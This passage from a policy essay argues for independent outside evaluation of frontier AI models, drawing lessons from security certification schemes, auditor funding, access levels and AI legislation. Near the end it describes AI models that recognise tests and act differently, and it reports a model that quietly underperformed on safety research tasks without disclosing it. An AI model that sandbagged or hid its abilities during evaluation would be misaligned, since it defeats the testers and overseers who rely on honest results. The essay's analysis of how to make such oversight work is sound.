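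AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, commits Transluce to giving developers advance notice of a security vulnerability, which must be reproducible, clearly undesirable, likely to help attackers soon and possible to fix. Most problems with a model's behaviour don't meet that definition, and Transluce treats them as a separate category. Without this distinction, a developer could call any embarrassing result a vulnerability and ask for time to fix it before publication.

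AEF-1 is voluntary. A developer can ignore it, and an evaluator that insists on it may lose the work to one that doesn't.

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they can justify, using AI Assurance Levels (AALs) from 1 to 4. Like an Evaluation Assurance Level, the grade would not be a safety score.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
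| AAL-1 | The auditor examines particular systems and relies heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and wider coverage of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
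| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's autumn work at Anthropic has features of AAL-2, since the team used interviews and internal data instead of relying on the company's published claims. But it covered only one kind of risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, and to examine the company as a whole. They warn against judging an entire system by testing one component, a mistake many buyers of the IBM 4758 made.

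The paper also proposes that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between the industry and auditing. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Some of the paper's more than 40 contributors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain business if developers adopted the plan, so who would supervise the auditors deserves careful scrutiny. The paper proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, under standards that the government approves.

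OpenAI has also published its own preferences for outside testing, in a September document that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The document names four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence in its safety cases holds up, whether its staff followed the conditions in them, and whether its training rewards deception. It also wants them to attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, which generally means that the tester sees some, but not all, of the system's internals.

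A developer that asks outsiders to check whether its staff followed its own rules invites more scrutiny than most security vendors do. The same OpenAI document would also give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. Both are reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but OpenAI wrote the terms and can change them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets the most detailed official terms for outside testing. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires companies that sign it to test those models internally and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them. A company may skip the outside evaluation if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20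 business days, and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code requires developers to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. It mentions at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. METR had three weeks with o3 in 2025, or about 15 business days, before the Code existed. The Code also bars developers from storing or analysing an evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission. That would address the kind of leak that may have helped Tencent, if evaluators could check that developers complied.

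"Adequate" leaves room for argument. To narrow it, Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026. They combine access to the model with information about it:

| Access level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the tester sends requests and reads the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the tester also sees or controls some internals | Substantial |
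| AL3 | White-box: the tester can examine the model's full internals | Comprehensive |

The levels describe how much access a tester has, and the amount needed depends on the test. A tester checking whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice can do a lot at AL1, but one who suspects that a model recognises tests and hides its abilities needs access to its internal activity.

The Code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding, and companies that haven't signed can try to show this by other means. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't explicitly require an outside evaluator. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act on these developers since August 2026.

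California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an outside test, so a developer could truthfully report that no outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports.

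AEF-1, the AI Assurance Levels, the access levels and OpenAI's principles are not legally binding. A signed contract such as Transluce's binds the parties, but only for the length of the pilot, and the public can't enforce it.

### Pooling the developers' money

Few donors and governments can pay for large teams inside every leading developer indefinitely. Charging developers would raise more money, but if each developer hired its own tester, the arrangement would recreate the conflict of interest in Common Criteria. A pooled fund would collect money from all the developers and let someone else assign their testers, as the Gujarat trial did with factories and their auditors.

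Suppose a tester earns $1 million a year from each of four developers. If it publishes a harsh report and the developer goes elsewhere, it loses a quarter of its income. If the four pay the same $4 million into a fund and an independent board assigns the work, that developer can't switch testers. This works only if the payments are compulsory, because otherwise a developer could threaten to withdraw money that funds every tester. The developers also mustn't control the board, or they could jointly exclude a strict tester, which none of them could do alone.

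Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must help fund the board, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. Copying this model for AI would therefore pool the money for supervision, but each company would still pay its own auditor.

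Developers already pool some money voluntarily. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent research, including new ways to test models. Its grants don't pay for a required assessment of each new model.

A pool would also leave developers able to influence evaluations by deciding which evaluators to admit, what those evaluators see and which evidence they may publish. Developers already make these decisions for METR and Transluce, which work without a fee.

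### Security remedies and current AI practice

For each problem in the security record, the table shows the main remedy security schemes use and what AI developers and testers now do. The security remedies have often worked imperfectly. The AI column describes the best-documented arrangements, which few developers match.

| Problem | Security remedy | Present AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tester | A national body licenses laboratories and reviews their work | The developer chooses; no licence exists; METR and Transluce take no fee |
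| Scope | Protection Profiles fix the requirements for a category of product | Developer and tester negotiate; the EU Code sets some terms for companies that sign it |
| Version | The certificate names an exact version and settings | Some testers see internal models and checkpoints; outsiders usually can't confirm that users get the version tested |
| Predictable tests | Fresh malware, and newly generated inputs for encryption | New or secret questions, including NIST's small blind tests; the EU Code restricts developers' use of evaluators' questions |
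| Selective publication | AMTSO's standard requires test plans and disclosure of funding, but allows withdrawals | Testers can report that redactions affected their conclusions; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| Depth | Graded levels of vulnerability analysis | AI Assurance Levels proposed; no official body assigns them |
| Later changes | Maintenance, re-evaluation and approved patching processes | Automatic expiry proposed; whether the embedded testers must recheck a changed model is unknown |

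## Which lessons carry over to AI models

Security schemes have some remedy for each way that vendors influence tests, but they designed those remedies for products like routers and encryption chips. Applying the security record to AI models takes an argument with three premises:

1. Vendors of security products have influenced tests of their products, even when outsiders ran the tests.
2. An AI developer that tests its own model has at least as much influence over the result.
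3. The developer has similar reasons to use that influence.

If all three are true, other people shouldn't rely on a developer's own results until an outsider has checked them.

This argument by analogy can make the conclusion likely but can't prove it. It also doesn't imply that developers' results are false. A developer with every opportunity to skew a result may still report it honestly, but readers have no way to tell whether it has.

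If vendors managed to influence outside laboratories, using an outside evaluator is not enough on its own. But some outside checks did work. Gujarat's auditors became far more accurate once the factories stopped choosing and paying them, and FIPS 140 laboratories found security flaws in about half of the modules they examined. The security record therefore supports outside checks mainly when the developer doesn't control their terms.

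### How many vendors cheated

Cheating has been documented at only a few companies. The two clearest antivirus cases, Qihoo and Tencent, came to light within days of each other in 2015, while three laboratories were looking hard for manipulation. Either cheating was rare, or testers usually missed it because they seldom looked for it.

The known cases can't show how common cheating was, because nobody knows what fraction of cheating vendors testers catch. Two caught vendors would suggest that about four cheated if testers catch half of them, and about 20 if testers catch one in ten.

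A vendor can influence a test without cheating. Every Common Criteria vendor openly chooses its laboratory and proposes what the laboratory will examine. Patel sorts failed evaluations into nine classes and traces seven to decisions that the vendor's product team controls, many of them made before anyone hired a laboratory. He attributes little of the trouble to deceit. There is therefore strong evidence that vendors influence tests, but only weak evidence that they are often dishonest. An AI developer that chooses a narrow test can likewise publish a misleading result even if all its employees are honest.

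### What the developer's own testers know

An AI developer that writes the test questions, picks the model version, decides how much effort to put into testing and publishes the result has about as much influence over the test as anyone could. The usual objection to this concern is that the developer also knows the most about the model. Its staff can read the training records, remove the safeguards and retrain the model. If both the developer and an outsider tested honestly, the developer's report would often be better.

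That is a good reason to keep internal testing, but it doesn't reduce the developer's influence. Staff who know where a model is likely to fail also know which tests to avoid. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or approve a model early to meet its release date. They also warn of groupthink, in which colleagues keep their doubts to themselves. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) similarly argues that commercial priorities and organisational bias limit what internal reviews find.

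An outside evaluator who starts from scratch wastes much of what the developer knows, so it may be better to check the developer's work, as a financial auditor checks accounts that a company has prepared. The evaluator could rerun a sample of the tests, read the logs and look for dangers that the developer left out. Evaluators who work with several developers can also recognise a problem in one model that they have already seen in another.

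### Whether liability and reputation are enough

Like security vendors, AI developers want to sell their products and release them on time, but they may want a low score where a vendor wants a high one. Large developers also have a lot to lose from a scandal or lawsuit, which may keep them honest.

Reputation works only if someone can tell a careful company from a careless one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. But only 27% thought they had the expertise in-house, and 14% rated their ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, but if professional investors find it hard to assess these risks, ordinary customers probably can't do it either.

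Liability may make developers more careful about what they release, but it can also discourage them from reporting honestly what they found. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company that documents its system's weaknesses helps regulators, competitors and potential plaintiffs find them. A risk that the company recorded and didn't fix may do it more damage than one it never wrote down, and a competitor that publishes little avoids this problem.

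Anderson and Fuloria are more optimistic about liability when it falls on the buyer. The owners of factories and power stations lose money if a saboteur gets into their control systems, so they have reason to demand honest tests. Shell, for example, agreed to promote one private certifier's approval in its requirements for suppliers. Companies that buy AI could also demand honest tests for harms they would suffer themselves, such as an AI agent deleting their files. They have less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

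### How models differ from certified products

AI models differ from routers and antivirus programs in ways that affect how much they need outside checks and how well those checks can work.

**AI models have no agreed safety specification** comparable to the list of requirements for a router. Brundage and colleagues say that no detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI are universally accepted, and Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* adds that it isn't clear what an auditor should examine. This strengthens the case for outside checks, because a developer that sets its own pass mark has more freedom than a vendor that must meet a Protection Profile. But it also makes those checks less conclusive, because two honest testers may disagree about what "safe" means. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions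 from the same evidence.

**AI has few large developers and few qualified testers.** In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. A tester whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10% limit, or seven to stay within the 15% limit. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that only six companies signed the White House's September 2026 commitment on frontier AI. One of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. A specialist tester could therefore hardly avoid depending on a few clients.

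Testers that charge no fee can still depend on developers for resources. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that developers use to price their models. OpenAI paid for them, as Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

Checking AI developers is also affordable because there are few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. One deeper audit a year for each of six developers would cost at least $6 million in total, which is little for companies of their size. The shortage of testers is a bigger obstacle than the price, and it weakens the case for immediately requiring thorough outside tests of every model.

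Antivirus laboratories, like AI evaluators, handle dangerous material, but once vendors know about a malicious file, they can update their products to block it. No similar fix exists for instructions for making a pathogen. A tester who asks a model for such instructions needs an answer key, and publishing the key could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Outside checks matter more because the public can't do the checking itself, but only a few trusted people can do them, and everyone else has to take their word for the results.

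**Rapid releases.** A Common Criteria evaluation can take longer than the time between two generations of a model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. Only the developer can keep up with that pace, which weakens the case for having outsiders fully evaluate every version. The case for having them check how the developer tests remains as strong, because testing methods change more slowly than the models do.

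The case for outside checks is stronger for AI models than for most security products, because models can harm people who aren't customers and so can't take their business elsewhere. A firewall failure usually hurts the organisation that bought it, but if a model helps someone carry out a biological attack, most of the victims will never have paid for the model or agreed to its terms. The nearest security parallel is the British PIN terminal, which put cardholders' money at risk.

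Unlike a router that is sent a broken credential, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, so even an honest developer can publish a misleading result. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on safety research tasks without disclosing it. Developers that use models to write or grade safety tests therefore can't assume that the model is performing at full ability.

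This strengthens the case for a second opinion, but only from an outsider who can see the model's internal activity or records of its ordinary use. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best way to provide deep access, but not feasible at the time. METR's team now works in Anthropic's offices, so on-site evaluation has evidently become feasible there.

### Lessons that apply directly

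Some lessons don't depend on an agreed definition of a safe model, and developers could apply them to their next system card:

| Lesson | What the developer or tester would publish |
|---|---|
| Identify the version | The dated snapshot of the model, with its system prompt, safeguards and tools |
| Declare tests in advance | The question, the measure and the pass mark, all fixed before the first run |
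| Publish every result | All scores, including failures and abandoned tests, and the number of variants tried |
| State the scope | The dangers tested, the dangers left out, and what the tester was allowed to see |

Brundage and colleagues recommend declaring tests in advance, which scientists call pre-registration. This stops a tester from choosing the most flattering measure after seeing the results. But a developer could tailor its model to a plan published in advance, as NSS Labs feared antivirus vendors would do with their products. To prevent this, the tester can publish only a cryptographic hash of the plan before the test and the plan itself afterwards. The developer learns nothing from the hash, and readers can later use it to confirm that nobody changed the plan. If the questions are dangerous, the tester can keep them secret and still publish the scores.

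*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for reporting the scope and conditions of an AI evaluation. The report would state how the evaluators were selected and paid, any conflicts of interest, and how much access, time, money and computing power they had. It would also explain how to interpret the scores and what would make the findings obsolete. Much of this would fit on a page or two.

Even when an audit's scope is stated, it may be badly chosen. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Job applicants, like the buyers of Ivanti's VPN, could be dealing with a product whose audit left out the part that mattered to them.

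### Lessons that need adapting

**Fresh test data.** New questions for AI models are harder to get than new malware, so testers need to make each set last. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding canaries to the tests, which are distinctive pieces of text included only to detect leaks. Canaries can't prevent a leak, but if a later model can reproduce one, its developer has probably trained it on the test.

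Testers could also run their questions in a sealed computing environment where the developer can't read the questions and the tester can't copy the model. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

**Random assignment of testers.** A purely random draw could send an AI developer a tester with the wrong expertise, because someone who is good at hacking may know nothing about biological viruses. In Gujarat, any competent auditor could measure a factory's pollution. There are also far fewer AI developers than the hundreds of factories in Gujarat.

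A more practical system would pick a tester at random from those qualified for each subject. Even a small pool would help. If one of four qualified testers is lenient, a developer that knows which one can always pick that tester when allowed to choose, but would have only a 25% chance of getting it in a random draw.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and fund the system with industry fees. Because the fees would be opt-in, the plan would be easier to start, but a developer could avoid a strict auditor by not opting in.

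**Expiry of findings.** Common Criteria can tie a certificate to one version and allow maintenance for about two years. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors might examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and automatically monitor the model's behavior for customers. Deciding which changes matter is difficult because developers adjust their models constantly, and nobody has agreed how large a change in ability should trigger a new examination. Too low a threshold would make findings expire too soon to be useful, while too high a threshold would keep them in force after they no longer describe the model.

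### Why fixed grades don't transfer

An Evaluation Assurance Level makes sense only if there is a Security Target to check and the product stays the same during the evaluation. AI models meet neither condition, so buyers would learn very little about a model from a label such as "EAL4".

Brundage and colleagues identify two further problems with rigid standards. Once a measure becomes a target, companies work on the measure instead of the safety it was supposed to represent. Official standards also take years to revise, while AI can change a great deal within months. The group's own AI Assurance Levels avoid some of this because they grade how much an auditor had to take on trust, not how well a model meets a specification. Buyers may still misread the levels. The public has misread financial audits in a similar way for decades, tending to believe that an audit rules out fraud when auditors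 promise much less.

### The case against certifying models now

Some people want to go beyond better reports and have a recognised body certify AI systems. The main objection is that a certificate can reassure people without making them safer. Anderson and Fuloria cite a 2006 study by Ben Edelman, which found that websites certified by the privacy scheme TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be malicious as randomly chosen ones.

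A simple condition explains how this can happen. Suppose a certificate is worth *b* to a company, and that getting one costs a careful company *c*₁ and a careless company *c*₂. The certificate separates them only if

*c*₁ < *b* < *c*₂

Suppose a certificate is worth $5 million to a developer. A careful developer can get it for $1 million, but a careless one would first have to spend $20 million on repairs. Only the careful developer will apply, so buyers can infer that a certified developer is careful. But if the careless developer can pass by spending $2 million on paperwork, both will apply and buyers can't use the certificate to tell them apart. The careless developer may even want the certificate more, because it has more need to reassure buyers. Without an agreed specification, nobody can be confident that passing would cost a careless AI developer more than a careful one.

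Certification is also hard to abolish. Anderson and Fuloria warn that an established scheme can keep imposing costs on an industry even when most people think it is failing. Once a government requires a certificate, vendors have to buy it whatever they think of it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the same dilemma for AI policy generally, in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait.

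A certificate can also move blame to the wrong people. European law presumed that signatures made with certified electronic devices were valid. Anyone who bought such a device therefore risked unlimited liability for signatures they hadn't made, and hardly anyone bought one. An AI developer may instead use a certificate to defend itself against people its model has harmed. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

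### The case for certifying them anyway

Supporters of certification can reply that AI companies already use testing to reassure people. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk, describes people citing red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and audits as evidence of safety, even when the work was box-ticking. Refusing to certify models won't stop this, and it will leave each company free to decide what "tested" means, as British banks did when they called their terminals "evaluated".

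This is a good answer to the claim that certification would introduce false reassurance, but it doesn't show that certification would reduce it. An official certificate carries more authority than a system card, so a bad certificate could mislead more people.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues make a more positive case, based on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Anderson and Fuloria give his example of a town with 100 used cars for sale, 50 good ones worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $1,500. At that price few owners of good cars will sell, so the price falls towards $1,000 and nearly all the cars left on the market are bad. Similarly, an AI developer that spends heavily on safety can't charge more for it unless customers can see the difference, which a reliable certificate would let them do.

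Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to depend on what happens to people who use a system, rather than on test scores alone. That could work for a medical chatbot, because researchers can track patients' outcomes. It would work much less well for catastrophic risks, because several years without a biological attack would be weak evidence about whether a model could help with one.

Tlaie and Farrell respond to the objection that the testing industry isn't ready. They argue that today's informal habits will also become standards, so waiting can entrench bad practices just as acting early can. They suggest starting with the most capable models and the riskiest uses. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so the auditors may start work before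 anyone has agreed on what a good audit is.

### Certifying the testers instead

California has chosen the more cautious option of approving testers instead of models. The governor signed the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), in September 2026. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one. The state must also declare that publishing its criteria isn't an endorsement of any model. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors.

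Vetting testers avoids the biggest problem with certifying models, because the state can judge whether a tester is competent and independent without first defining what makes a model safe. It also limits the use of an audit as a legal shield.

But it leaves the main weakness of Common Criteria in place, because developers may choose their tester and pay it at market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. Common Criteria laboratories work on similar terms and still have a conflict of interest. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a tester, including for conflicts of interest. Common Criteria schemes have similar powers but have apparently never publicly revoked a licence for lax work.
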